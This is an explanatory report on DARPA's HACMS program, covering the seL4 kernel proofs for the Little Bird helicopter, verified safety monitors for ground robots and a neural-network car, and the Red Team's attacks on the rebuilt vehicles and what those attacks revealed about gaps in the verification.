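Confidentiality means that a component cannot receive information it is not authorized to have. To prove this, the team compared pairs of runs that differ only in data hidden from the component. If the component ends up in the same state in both runs, no information about the hidden data has reached it.

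These properties hold only for suitable policies. For example, authority confinement fails if an untrusted component is allowed to pass its rights to others. Confidentiality has stricter conditions. The kernel must switch between groups of components on a fixed schedule, because otherwise its scheduling decisions could reveal one group's activity to another. It must also disable all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention.

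### What the proofs cost

Klein and colleagues (2014) report the following effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving functional correctness | 11 |
| Proving authority confinement and integrity | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality, including changes to the kernel and earlier proofs | 3.4 |
| Connecting the C code to the machine code | 2 |

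The security proofs took little effort because the team could reason about the specification, which is much simpler than the code. The team estimates that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

Published figures for the size of the proof vary widely. Fisher and colleagues give 480,000 lines for the correctness proof, but in the 2014 paper this number covers all the proofs and specifications the team was then maintaining. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), a post on seL4 developer Gernot Heiser's blog, gives 165,000 handwritten lines for the original proof, compared with 8,500 lines of code and 4,900 lines of specification.

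Heiser's post also explains why dividing a system into parts can reduce the work of verification. One study found that the size of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement to prove. If verifying a specification of size S takes S² units of work, then verifying k equal parts takes k × (S/k)² = S²/k, so ten parts would take a tenth of the work. Heiser calls this calculation vastly oversimplified, because the parts need longer specifications in total and someone still has to prove that they work together.

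seL4 itself did not benefit from this. Almost everything in a microkernel depends on everything else, so the team had to prove many properties of the kernel as a whole. Compositional verification on the helicopter thus rested on a large proof that was not very compositional. But the team only had to do that proof once, and engineers can reuse it for other systems.

Designing and coding seL4 and completing all the proofs specific to it took about 20 person-years, excluding the general proof tools, according to Klein and colleagues (2018). Another microkernel of similar size took 6 person-years without any proof. A standard cost model gives an estimate of more than 45.9 person-years for certifying seL4's code at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. For a new system that fits the approach, the team expects the remaining proof work to take weeks. This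 is a general estimate, not a measurement from the Little Bird.

### From an architecture diagram to kernel objects

An engineer might draw the mission computer as a few boxes and arrows, but the running system contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. A single wrong capability could allow a connection that isn't in the diagram. The seL4 team therefore built tools to generate the detailed configuration and prove that it matches the design.

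1. **The component description.** Engineers describe the components and their connections in CAmkES, a platform for building systems on seL4. A connection can be a remote procedure call, where one component calls a function in another, an area of shared memory, or a simple signal.
2. **The generated code.** CAmkES generates the code that carries data across each connection. For a remote procedure call, it can also generate a proof that the call has the same effect as calling the function directly.
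3. **The list of objects and capabilities.** CAmkES writes out the full initial configuration in a language called capDL. This includes details such as which page of memory appears at which address in which component.
4. **Start-up.** The first program to run after the kernel starts, called the initialiser, has access to all available memory. It reads the capDL description, creates the objects and hands out the capabilities.
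5. **Operation.** Once the components are running, the kernel's proofs of authority confinement and integrity apply.

To relate the CAmkES description to the capDL list, a generated proof groups the kernel objects by component and compares the rights between groups with the connections in the design. If the design gives the camera no right to write to the mission manager's memory, no combination of capabilities in the list gives it that right either. Engineers can check such a claim automatically by searching the policy graph for the corresponding arrow.

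The team proved that, at start-up, the initialiser either stops or produces a system with exactly the objects and capabilities in the capDL description, though their physical addresses in memory may differ. The integrity proof shows that a correctly configured system stays within its policy, so it relies on this result to establish that the system starts out correctly configured.

The chain starts at the CAmkES description. The AADL model that AGREE and Resolute analysed is one level higher. Trusted Build generated the helicopter's software from that model, and most of Trusted Build has no proof.

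### Which ground station may command the helicopter

Isolation can ensure that every command passes through the component that checks permissions, but someone still has to specify what that component should do. The helicopter follows STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that allows any compliant ground station to control any compliant unmanned aircraft. The AGREE example with a list of permitted stations was a simplified version of this protocol, which has several levels of control. For example, one station might be allowed to move the camera while another can set a new route.

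Cofer and colleagues modelled this protocol and used AGREE to verify two main requirements:

- The helicopter does not act on a message from a station that lacks the level of control the message requires.
- The helicopter grants a level of control only if it is appropriate to the aircraft's current state and to the station's permissions.

The contracts have to refer to earlier events, because whether a station may set a waypoint depends on what the helicopter granted it before. AGREE supports such contracts.

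The AGREE result and the kernel's proofs depend on each other. AGREE assumes that components influence each other only through the connections in the model. If the camera software could overwrite the list of permissions in memory, the AGREE proof would still be valid for the model but would no longer apply to the helicopter. seL4 rules out such interference, but it cannot detect a permission component that misreads the list.

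Boeing added components for authentication and levels of control during Phase 2, while also rewriting part of the mission software in Ivory. Cofer and colleagues report verifying the protocol in the model, but they don't report a proof that the code satisfies the components' contracts.

### Gaps in the argument

The teams are open about most of the gaps.

| Part of the argument | Gap |
|---|---|
| Security of the whole system | engineers connected the kernel's guarantees to this claim by informal reasoning |
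| Start-up | the proof covers a precise model of the initialiser, not its code, and about 1,200 lines of the kernel's own start-up code are also unproved |
| Communication | the team demonstrated the full proof for one type of remote procedure call, but not for shared memory or signals |
| Confidentiality | the proof does not cover timing channels, where one component learns something from how long another takes |
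| Hardware | the proofs assume that it works correctly, and also rely on some unproved assembly code and cache management |
| Flight computer | its operating system, VxWorks, had no comparable proof |

The kernel's theorems can show that the camera has no direct access to the flight computer, but an engineer still has to reason informally from this and many similar facts to the conclusion that an attacker cannot take over the helicopter. The engineer could overlook a route or misjudge what a trusted component does. This informal step matters most for the question of composition. Klein and colleagues (2018) think a single theorem about the whole system is feasible but acknowledge that their tools did not yet provide one.

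The proofs may also not have applied to the helicopter's processor. Cofer and colleagues describe the original mission computer as an x86 machine and don't mention a replacement. The 2014 paper calls the x86 version of seL4 unverified, and the 2018 article lists its proofs as current only for certain ARM processors. If the helicopter kept its x86 processor, the proofs did not strictly apply to its kernel, though they would still be a reason for confidence because the two versions were closely related. Even on ARM, the version with hardware support for virtual machines had only the functional correctness proof in 2018.

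A compromised device driver could also get around the kernel by using direct memory access, which lets many devices write to memory without going through the processor. The security proofs effectively assume that direct memory access is switched off. Some computers have a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, and Klein and colleagues (2018) suggest using it when a virtual machine controls a device directly. Isolation then also depends on that unit and its settings.

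The integrity proof also does not cover whether a component gets enough processor time. The seL4 team separately calculated the longest time the kernel could delay its response to an urgent event. The first result was about one second, which led them to redesign parts of the kernel. Afterwards, the calculated limit on a test board was 481 microseconds, and the longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds. In 2014, they had not yet verified all of the changes. The helicopter was less exposed to this problem than many vehicles because its time-critical flight control ran on a separate computer.

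That computer was also the last part the team worked on. In Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress With Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016), Cofer said the team had so far applied its methods only to the helicopter's mission computer. Boeing had meanwhile moved the flight software to VxWorks, which doubled its size to about 40,000 lines. In Phase 3, the engineers rewrote the input and output code and the outer control loops in Ivory. Outer loops typically set targets for the faster loops that keep an aircraft stable.

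The flight computer kept VxWorks because of its particular hardware. The team considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. This arrangement is reasonable protection against a remote attacker, who would have to get past the mission computer first. It doesn't help if the flight software contains a mistake, or if a command that the mission computer correctly passes on triggers a flaw in it.

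### Isolation and correct output

Isolation suits claims such as "the camera software cannot send commands to the flight computer". This claim concerns communication paths between components, and the kernel can enforce it whatever program the camera's virtual machine runs, including an attacker's. Under the composition rule, the engineers can leave the camera's guarantee empty. If the other components' guarantees imply the security property, nothing the camera software does can invalidate the proof.

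Isolation is not enough when a claim about the helicopter depends on what the camera software reports. Suppose the helicopter navigates by landmarks, and the software places a hill 50 metres too far to the left. seL4 will deliver this report to the mission manager unaltered. The mission manager can reject an impossible position, but an error of 50 metres may look plausible. To rule out such an error, the engineers would need to guarantee that the camera's reports are accurate, which requires evidence about the software that isolation had allowed them to leave unverified.

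Klein and colleagues (2018) also expect the approach to become less useful if the architecture changes during operation, or if a property depends on many trusted components or very large ones. They suggest building a library of verified parts, such as filters and monitors, that engineers could place between untrusted software and the rest of a system.

The Little Bird's geofence was an early example of a monitor that overrides other software, in this case to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the geofence functionally correct and that seL4 protected it from tampering. A geofence can limit the damage from a bad instruction without identifying the source of the mistake, but it depends on accurate position readings, which seL4 cannot guarantee.

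## How a ground robot's safety monitor was derived from a physical model

seL4's isolation guarantee would be the same if the Little Bird never left the ground. A claim such as "the robot will not drive into an obstacle" is different, because it also depends on speeds, distances and brakes. A HACMS team led by Carnegie Mellon University worked on claims of this kind, mainly with the LandShark, a small military robot that carries a camera and a paintball gun.

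*High-Assurance SPIRAL*, by Franchetti, Low and colleagues, describes how the team proved that, in a mathematical model, the robot drives safely as long as a certain condition holds. They generated a monitor from the proof, a small program that checks the condition while the robot drives and triggers the brakes if the condition fails. The software that chooses the route can stay unverified, like the camera software on the helicopter. But the monitor protects the real robot only if the model describes that robot correctly.

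### A model of control and motion

The robot's computer makes decisions at separate moments, while the robot itself moves continuously. A hybrid model covers both, combining discrete control decisions with differential equations for the motion. The team's model repeats a cycle of three steps:

1. The obstacle takes any velocity up to a maximum speed V. It may turn or change speed instantly, so the model covers walls as well as other vehicles.
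2. The controller brakes as hard as it can, stays stopped if the robot is already stationary, or chooses a new acceleration and curve. It may choose the last option only if a safety condition holds.
3. The robot and the obstacle move for at most ε seconds, for example 0.02. The controller cannot change its decision during this time.

The robot steers by the dynamic window method, driving along circular arcs. At each decision, the software finds the speeds and turns that avoid a collision. It keeps those that the robot can reach within a short time, called the dynamic window, and picks one that brings the robot closer to its goal. The model leaves out the goal and allows any choice that meets the safety condition, so a single proof covers a family of controllers.

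No controller can stop someone from walking into a robot, so the team proved passive safety, meaning that the robot is stationary in any collision. A robot that stops in the path of a truck satisfies this property even if the truck hits it.

With v for the robot's speed, p and o for the positions of the robot and the obstacle, A for the robot's maximum acceleration and b for its braking deceleration, the theorem is:

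v = 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ ε > 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ⇒ [model] (v ≠ 0 ⇒ p ≠ o)

The square brackets mean that the statement following them is true after every possible run of the model. The theorem has the form of a contract that assumes the robot starts at rest with working brakes and guarantees passive safety however long the robot drives.

### The stopping-distance condition

Franchetti and colleagues state the safety condition without deriving it, but for a fixed obstacle the derivation needs only basic mechanics. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at its maximum rate immediately after a check and cannot brake until the next check.

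- During the interval, it travels εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε.
- It then needs a further (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop, which equals v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Adding the two distances gives the condition:

distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

This matches the published condition with V set to zero. The article prints the formula twice, once with ε in place of ε². The version with ε must be a misprint, because Aε/2 is a speed and cannot be added to a distance. The formula the team turned into code has ε².

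Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², can accelerate at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The condition requires 1 + 1.5 × (0.005 + 0.2) metres, or about 1.31 m. If the obstacle is any closer, the robot has to brake.

The monitor measures the distance to an obstacle cautiously, as the larger of the distances along two perpendicular axes. An obstacle 1.2 m ahead and 1.2 m to the side counts as 1.2 m away, although the straight-line distance is 1.7 m. But the model treats the robot and the obstacle as points, so engineers have to add a margin for their size.

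The proof holds for every positive value of b, but an engineer has to supply a specific number for the monitor to use. The same is true of the other quantities. The table shows how much room the example robot would need if one of its assumptions were wrong.

| The monitor assumes | In reality | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| everything in the example | the same | 1.31 m |
| braking at 2 m/s² | braking at 1 m/s² | 2.41 m |
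| a decision every 0.1 s | a delay of 0.5 s | 2.69 m |
| a fixed obstacle | an obstacle approaching at 1 m/s | 2.46 m |
| an exact position | the obstacle is 0.5 m closer than it seems | 1.81 m |

With the weaker brakes, the monitor would still let the robot accelerate when it was just over 1.31 m from the obstacle. The robot could then hit the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s, even though every step of the proof would be correct. During HACMS, a poor model of deceleration did let the Red Team cause a crash.

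Another part of the robot, or its surroundings, has to guarantee each assumption in the table. The operating system, for example, has to guarantee the delay, and in this case a longer delay would be even more dangerous than losing half the braking power.

### Proving the condition and checking the model

The team proved the theorem in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid models. Such a proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout every cycle. For a fixed obstacle, a suitable invariant is that a moving robot is more than v²/(2b) away from it. When the robot brakes in a straight line, the remaining distance and v²/(2b) shrink by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. When the robot accelerates, the stopping-distance condition ensures that the invariant will hold at the end of the interval.

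Curved paths make the proof harder because the equations of motion no longer have polynomial solutions. *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017), Carnegie Mellon University's final report on the project, explains that the team used differential invariants to prove that a property continues to hold without solving the equations. KeYmaera X reduces the whole claim to statements about real numbers, which an automatic procedure checks.

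To connect the proof to a real robot, the team used ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X. ModelPlex turns the model into formulas that compare the values before and after each step, and proves that these formulas are correct. They allow two kinds of check:

- **The controller's decision.** If the controller chooses to accelerate, the monitor checks that the acceleration is within the robot's limits, that the curve fits its speed and that the stopping-distance condition holds.
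- **The observed motion.** The monitor checks whether the model can explain what happened since the last step. An obstacle that moved faster than V would fail this check.

Checking the motion can reveal a wrong value of b, but possibly too late. The robot with weak brakes would lose only 0.1 m/s in its first 0.1 seconds of braking, whereas the model predicts 0.2 m/s. But in the worst case above, the robot needs 2.2 m to stop and has only 1.1 m left when it starts braking. The check would help more if the robot had already braked somewhere with more room.

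### From the formula to machine code

The team generated the monitor's code with High-Assurance SPIRAL, an extension of an existing code generator for fast numerical software. It works in four steps:

1. **Restating the condition.** SPIRAL expresses the condition as a comparison between a polynomial and a distance. For the robot in the example, this is 0.25v² + 0.15v + 0.0075 < distance.
2. **Rewriting.** SPIRAL repeatedly replaces each expression with an equivalent one that is closer to code. For example, it turns the polynomial into a loop of multiplications and additions.
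3. **Allowing for rounding.** Computers round real numbers, so the program stores each one as an interval that contains the true value. If the intervals for the two sides of a comparison overlap, the answer is "unknown" instead of true or false.
4. **Compiling.** SPIRAL writes the result as a C program, which a compiler translates into machine code.

The monitor stays safe under rounding only if the robot treats "unknown" as a reason to brake.

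Franchetti's lecture slides, *High Assurance Spiral*, report that the resulting program has 150 lines of assembly code and runs in 30 to 80 nanoseconds, a negligible part of a 20-millisecond control interval. They also report that SPIRAL's version took 96 processor cycles, compared with 2,586 for a version that uses APRON, a general library for interval arithmetic. When the two sides differed by only about 10⁻¹⁵, SPIRAL's version gave a definite answer every time, while the APRON version did so 45% of the time.

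The evidence is weaker for the later steps than for the earlier ones:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model is passively safe | proof in KeYmaera X |
| The monitor formula fits the model | proof generated by ModelPlex |
| Rewriting preserves the formula's meaning | rules checked in GAP, a computer algebra system |
| Rounding cannot produce a wrong definite answer | a mathematical argument about intervals |
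| The machine code matches the C program | trust in the compiler |
| A, b, ε and V have the right values | measurements or estimates by engineers |

Franchetti and colleagues write that each rewriting rule "is formally verified", but their final report says only that each one "needs to be". According to Carnegie Mellon University, a complete formalisation in the proof assistant Coq was still under way when the project ended. The final report is probably more reliable, because it also describes the checks in GAP.

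The team studied using the verified compiler CompCert to close the gap in the last software step, compilation. But the fast version of the monitor relies on instructions that process several numbers at once, and the team compiled it with Intel's compiler. Rearranging code before compiling it with CompCert recovered some of the lost speed. In one test on a basic numerical routine, it made CompCert's output 3.5 times faster.

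### The demonstrations and the spoofed GPS signal

The team demonstrated its work at the end of the first two phases of HACMS. In Phase 1, the LandShark drove towards a cone four times. Franchetti lists the set-up of each run, and Franchetti and colleagues describe the main results:

| Run | Obstacle monitor | False GPS signal | Spoofing detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | no | off | baseline, no result given |
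| 2 | on | no | off | stopped in front of the obstacle |
| 3 | on | yes | off | ran over the cone |
| 4 | on | yes | on | made an emergency stop |

In the third run, the monitor worked as designed. It used GPS to locate the robot relative to a known obstacle, and the false signal gave the wrong position. The proof assumed that the position was correct, so it no longer applied.

The team defended the robot by comparing its GPS readings with those from its wheel encoders, which measure how far the wheels have turned. In normal driving, the two should show nearly the same movement. The detector averages the difference over periods of several lengths and triggers the brakes if any average is too far from zero to be plausible. Short periods reveal large errors quickly, while longer ones can reveal small errors that random noise would otherwise hide.

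In tests on another robot, the CoBot, smaller errors took much longer to detect. The researchers made one of its four wheel encoders report too little movement. Detection took 2.8 seconds on average when the encoder missed half of the movement, 49.7 seconds when it missed 10%, and 396.2 seconds when it missed 5%. At 2 m/s, a robot covers 5.6 m in 2.8 seconds, much more than the stopping distance in the example. A spoofing detector therefore doesn't restore the monitor's guarantee by itself. Engineers also need to know how far off the estimated position can be before the detector responds, and add that distance to the safety margin.

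The team also developed a detector that keeps track of every position the robot could be in, given its last position, its possible acceleration and the accuracy of its sensors. Suppose the robot must be between 11 and 13 m along a track, and GPS is accurate to within 2 m. A GPS reading of 20 m leaves no possible position, so the detector reports an attack. A reading of 14 m is consistent with a position between 12 and 13 m, so the detector accepts it, even if an attacker has shifted it slightly.

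This detector never raises a false alarm if the stated limits on noise and acceleration are correct. Franchetti and colleagues give a theorem that no detector that has the same information and raises no false alarms can catch an attack this one misses. But some attacks remain undetectable, because a careful attacker can keep the false readings physically plausible.

In another check on the LandShark, software drew a simple picture of what the camera should see, given the reported angles of the camera, turret and gun, and compared it with the real image. The researchers also estimated a car's speed to within 2.5 km/h from sound recorded by several microphones, so an attacker faking the speed reading would have to fake a matching sound as well.

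The team used the same obstacle monitor on an American-built car, where it was meant to stop a malicious driver from steering into an obstacle. Franchetti's slides mention only a simulator of this car, but later accounts describe the real vehicle. Neither the article nor the final report gives speeds, stopping distances or the number of trials for the car or the LandShark. The demonstrations show that the generated code can run on real vehicles and stop them, but without those figures they provide little evidence of how reliably it does so.

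Carnegie Mellon University also lists the Little Bird, the quadcopter and a self-driving truck among the platforms for its technology. In the last phase, Boeing and HRL, another HACMS participant, used the tools themselves to prove algorithms and generate code.

### VeriPhy and the remaining gaps

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) developed a new way to turn a KeYmaera X model into machine code, partly funded by the same HACMS contract. They write that High-Assurance SPIRAL's verification "is not end-to-end", because it does not prove that interval arithmetic and compilation preserve the model's meaning. Two of them, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, had also worked on High-Assurance SPIRAL, so their criticism is informed.

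VeriPhy generates a "sandbox", a verified program that surrounds an unverified controller. In each cycle, the sandbox gets a decision from the controller, checks it, and replaces it with a safe action if the check fails or returns "unknown". It then reads the sensors and checks whether the motion fits the physical model. A chain of proofs that uses the verified compiler CakeML connects the model to the machine code.

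Bohrer and colleagues tested VeriPhy on a small robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. Because the robot stops almost instantly, they used a simpler model in which the controller sets the speed directly. The robot may drive only if its distance from the obstacle is at least εV, where ε is the maximum control interval, 0.22 seconds, and V is now the robot's own top speed. This minimum distance is 5.5 cm. The distance readings included a margin of about 3 cm for errors in sensing and stopping.

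The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. One controller drove safely, while another was designed to speed up near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode the faulty controller and braked about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. When an obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, so the monitor still allowed useful driving.

VeriPhy still depends on several things that its proofs do not cover:

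- The sensors and the software that reads them must be accurate.
- The procedure that settles questions about real numbers must be correct.
- Some hand-written translations between proof tools must be correct.
- The unverified controller must not be able to overwrite the sandbox's memory.

A verified kernel such as seL4 could provide the memory protection, so that a guarantee about software would support a claim about physical motion. There is no similar solution if the physical model is wrong. When the motion does not fit the model, VeriPhy reports a violation and can hand over to emergency measures, but it cannot guarantee that they will work.

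### A neural network that drives a car

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), Prebet, Teuber and Platzer applied these methods to a simulated highway car whose neural network chooses whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. They proved in KeYmaera X that a car will never hit another car in the same lane if its controller respects certain conditions. One condition contains the term (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) from the LandShark monitor.

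The new model handles uncertain brakes better than the LandShark model, which has a single value for braking. The new model requires only a minimum braking force that the car can always achieve, and it assumes that the car ahead may brake harder than that. The proof allows the actual braking force and reaction time to vary during the trip, but engineers still have to establish the minimum force and the maximum reaction time.

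When the team tried to apply the proof to the simulator, they found that the simulator's "brake" action did not always slow the car. In the default settings of the networks supplied with the case study, the action lowered a target speed by 5 units. If the car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, braking reduced the target to 15, and the car sped up to reach it. In the written specification, braking slows a moving car, so a proof based on that specification did not apply to these networks.

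Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network with direct control over acceleration. They then used a tool called NCubeV to search for situations in which the network's choice would violate the proved conditions. In 3.6 hours, the tool found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs. Simulations based on examples from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car in front braked hard, there were 3,593 crashes.

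The network's training rarely included hard braking. In a separate test with 1,000 starting situations that a safe controller could handle, the network crashed in 99.6% of runs when the car ahead braked hard. The team added a monitor that replaced unsafe actions with braking, which eliminated the crashes. A "shield" that selected the network's highest-ranked safe action also prevented every crash.

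These results are strong, but the monitor was a Python program without VeriPhy's guarantees about compiled code. The shield would also normally check that the surroundings behave as the model predicts, but the simulator differed from the model so often that the full check would have switched the shield off in most situations. The team therefore kept only the most safety-critical parts of the check.

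A second network, trained with more hard braking, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations based on them produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. The test runs had missed these situations, which is a good reason to search for failures with a proof tool even when a network seems to perform perfectly.

In 221 of those simulations, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which should have been impossible according to the proof. The simulator was at fault because it calculates motion in short time steps, and these were too coarse to reproduce the braking accurately. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, while the network's own mistakes almost always remained. Prebet and colleagues acknowledge that in other cases the model might be wrong instead. Here they could refer to a written specification,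 but developers do not always have one.

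## What attackers could and could not do to the HACMS vehicles

People who model a vehicle may not notice what their model leaves out, so DARPA also paid its Red Team to look for weaknesses in the HACMS vehicles. The team worked from August 2012 to May 2017 and attacked the finished vehicles, including their unverified parts.

### The Red Team and its rules

Three organisations shared the Red Team's work, according to its final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017). Draper, a non-profit engineering company, led the team. Assured Information Security (AIS), a company that tests computer systems by attacking them, did most of the hands-on work. Oxford University contributed a model checker and long experience with formal methods.

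Fisher and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker has all the source code and design documents but no physical access to the vehicle. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could launch them against many vehicles at once, across a wide area. Giving attackers the source code made the test harder to pass and meant that a good result could not depend on the design staying secret.

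The Red Team had six weeks at the start of the program and another six after each of the first two phases. It also checked whether each rebuilt vehicle still worked as intended, since a team could otherwise have secured its vehicle by removing most of its functions.

Several kinds of attack did not count:

- attacks that required physical access to the vehicle
- attacks on the hardware, which the program assumed to be correct
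- radio jamming, which the Air Team had assumed it could not prevent
- attacks on many aspects of communications security, which the program ruled out of scope early on

AIS began by studying manuals and design documents and watching the vehicle in normal use. The testers then built a rough model of the system and guessed where the developers had run short of time or had to compromise. They took the software apart, starting with those places, and followed the data passing between components. They looked for unchecked inputs, leaked information, missing authentication, unprotected messages and ways to exhaust the computer's resources. Finally, they tried to show that each suspected weakness had a visible effect.

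Draper and Oxford also used formal methods to search for flaws. Oxford's model checker, FDR, tests whether a program can do only what its specification allows. The seL4 team proved this same relation for its kernel. Draper's engineers wrote a translator, CspGen, that turns C code into a model for FDR. A mistake in the translator could hide a vulnerability, so they proved its core method sound for a simplified programming language.

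These tools had modest results on HACMS code. The engineers proved that a small program from Galois switches two lights on and off only in the expected order. They also confirmed that Tower's rules prevent deadlocks and similar errors between tasks, but only for the numbers of tasks and variables used in some example programs. Most of the evidence about whole vehicles therefore comes from the AIS testers.

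### Break-ins at the start and remote attacks in Phase 1

The Red Team found serious vulnerabilities in every original vehicle. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then take over flying it. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer cared more about ensuring that someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out. Cofer and colleagues add that the radio link was unencrypted and that attackers could flood it with messages.

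The Red Team broke into the Little Bird within an hour. DARPA recounts in its case study of the program that Boeing's engineers had been confident the aircraft was immune to cyber-attack. Cofer and colleagues attribute the break-in to configuration and memory problems involving third-party components. From the first computer they compromised, the attackers easily reached the flight-control computer.

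The teams rebuilding the vehicles received these findings. Some were outside the program's scope, and the rest helped the teams decide where to focus their verification work.

After Phase 1, the Red Team tried to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter over the radio and could not break in. Fisher and colleagues report that a penetration-testing expert at DARPA called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". However, according to Draper Laboratory, the Red Team's assessments between phases and regular contact with the builders revealed many additional vulnerabilities, which the builders then removed.

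One public example is a replay attack on an early version of the quadcopter's communication software, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The attacker doesn't need to read the message or know the key, because the recording carries valid authentication. An old command to climb could therefore take effect when the operator wants the drone to land.

The Phase 1 guarantee that the drone drops every unauthenticated or malformed message does not rule out replay attacks, because a replayed message is both authentic and well formed. A stronger specification would also require each message to be new. Analysts noticed the problem while preparing a formal model. They later showed that FDR could find it too, both in a hand-built model and in one that CspGen extracted from the C code. Rediscovering a known flaw is useful but less impressive than finding a new one.

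### Attacks from inside the aircraft

In Phase 2, the Red Team received access instead of having to find its own way in. It had full administrator rights in the Linux partition that ran the camera software and could run any code there. After six weeks, it had failed to break into either aircraft remotely, escape the partition, or disrupt the rest of the vehicle.

In one test, attackers launched an attack from inside the partition while the quadcopter was flying. Fisher and colleagues report that the attack completely destroyed the vision application but did not affect any flight-critical function.

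This tested isolation better than the remote attacks did, because the attackers could spend their time on the barriers inside the vehicle. A remote attack never tests those barriers if nobody finds a way in.

The Phase 3 flights of the Little Bird went beyond the original threat model, because one attack began with a device that somebody had plugged into the helicopter. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks:

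| Starting point | What the attack tried to do |
|---|---|
| A compromised maintenance device in the USB socket normally used for a data-logging drive | spread from the logging software to other mission software and disable the camera |
| Malicious code in the camera software, as if a supplier had delivered it that way | change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated restricted airspace |

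Both failed against the final software. Two test pilots were on board while the Red Team attacked, which DARPA emphasises as a sign of confidence in the software. The pilots were in less danger than this suggests, because the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions and take over.

These flights showed that the defences worked against selected attacks on a full-sized helicopter. The six-week assessments provide better evidence about attacks the builders had not anticipated.

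### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2021, four years after the program ended, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas. Aerospace Village's programme, *DEFCON 29*, describes the hacking challenge there. The drone was working but could not fly. Visitors got WiFi access to an isolated virtual machine on its mission computer. They had to break out of the virtual machine and read or change the encryption keys that protected the drone's telemetry, the data it exchanges with the ground.

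In a video, attackers entered a conventional version of the drone through an unpatched flaw in the camera software, took control by overwriting the keys, and flew the drone back to their own base. In the HACMS version, an attacker could still crash the camera software or its whole virtual machine, but the operator kept control and could restart the virtual machine from the ground.

Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that the demo was the first time DARPA had invited all comers to attack the system. Nobody succeeded, according to Ray Richards of DARPA, one of the program's former managers. Gernot Heiser (2021) told seL4's users that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively".

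The result is consistent with the Phase 2 tests but adds little to them. Participants in the in-person workshops had at most 12 hours at the venue, spread over two days, compared with the Red Team's six weeks. The challenge brought in new people, who may have tried ideas that the Red Team had missed. But its only goal was to cross one boundary on one computer. It did not test the radio link, the geofence or any of the ground vehicles.

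### What the Red Team's final report found

Draper Laboratory concluded that the final vehicles resisted most forms of attack to a degree "rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". In the last phase, its team found no memory corruption, faults in mathematical operations or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed.

The same report also describes three categories of vulnerabilities that remained in the final vehicles. Each category affects a different part of a compositional argument.

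| Category | What went wrong | Part of the argument affected |
|---|---|---|
| Specification weaknesses | the specification or physical model did not match what people intended or how the vehicle behaved | the guarantee for the whole vehicle, or its assumptions about the physical world |
| Communication weaknesses | messages lacked adequate protection | the assumption that only authorised users can send valid commands |
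| Toolchain misuse | users expected guarantees that a tool did not provide | component contracts that nobody had actually established |

**Specification weaknesses.** The Red Team found a way to make an air vehicle violate its geofence. Draper Laboratory doesn't explain how, or say whether the vehicle was the quadcopter or the Little Bird, both of which had geofences by Phase 3.

An aircraft can behave unsafely even when its code has no errors. Suppose its specification requires it to brake as soon as it leaves the permitted area. If it reaches the boundary at 15 m/s and slows down at 3 m/s², it will travel another 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 m before it stops. The software meets its specification, but the aircraft could endanger people outside the permitted area. The specification should have required braking to begin before the boundary.

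The second example was a technique for making a ground vehicle crash into obstacles by exploiting its software's overestimate of how quickly it could brake. A malicious operator or compromised route planner could choose speeds that passed the software's stopping-distance check but were too fast for the vehicle to stop in time.

Draper Laboratory doesn't name the ground vehicle. The program's ground vehicles included the LandShark, the GVR-Bot, the self-driving Heavy Equipment Transporter and an American-built car. Franchetti and colleagues also list a self-driving truck with the Autonomous Mobility Applique System, a kit for automating military trucks. That truck may have been the Heavy Equipment Transporter.

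The LandShark and the car seem less likely, because their known demonstrations took place at the end of Phases 1 and 2, while the crash is listed among the problems that remained in the final assessment. According to Draper Laboratory, a new vehicle joined at the start of Phase 3, and a photo caption in DARPA's case study describes the AIS attackers working on a heavy equipment transporter. The transporter would also be easy to model badly, since a heavy load changes how a truck brakes. It is a plausible candidate, but the public record does not confirm it.

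It is also unclear which software contained the poor model. Carnegie Mellon University's monitor depends on a braking value, but Draper Laboratory doesn't say that this monitor was running when the vehicle crashed. The incident illustrates a known limit of such proofs, but it doesn't show that this monitor failed.

The Red Team found that nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles had a critical counterpart in the final vehicles. Draper Laboratory doesn't blame the HACMS tools, because their developers had never claimed to provide proven cryptographic protection and much of communications security was out of scope.

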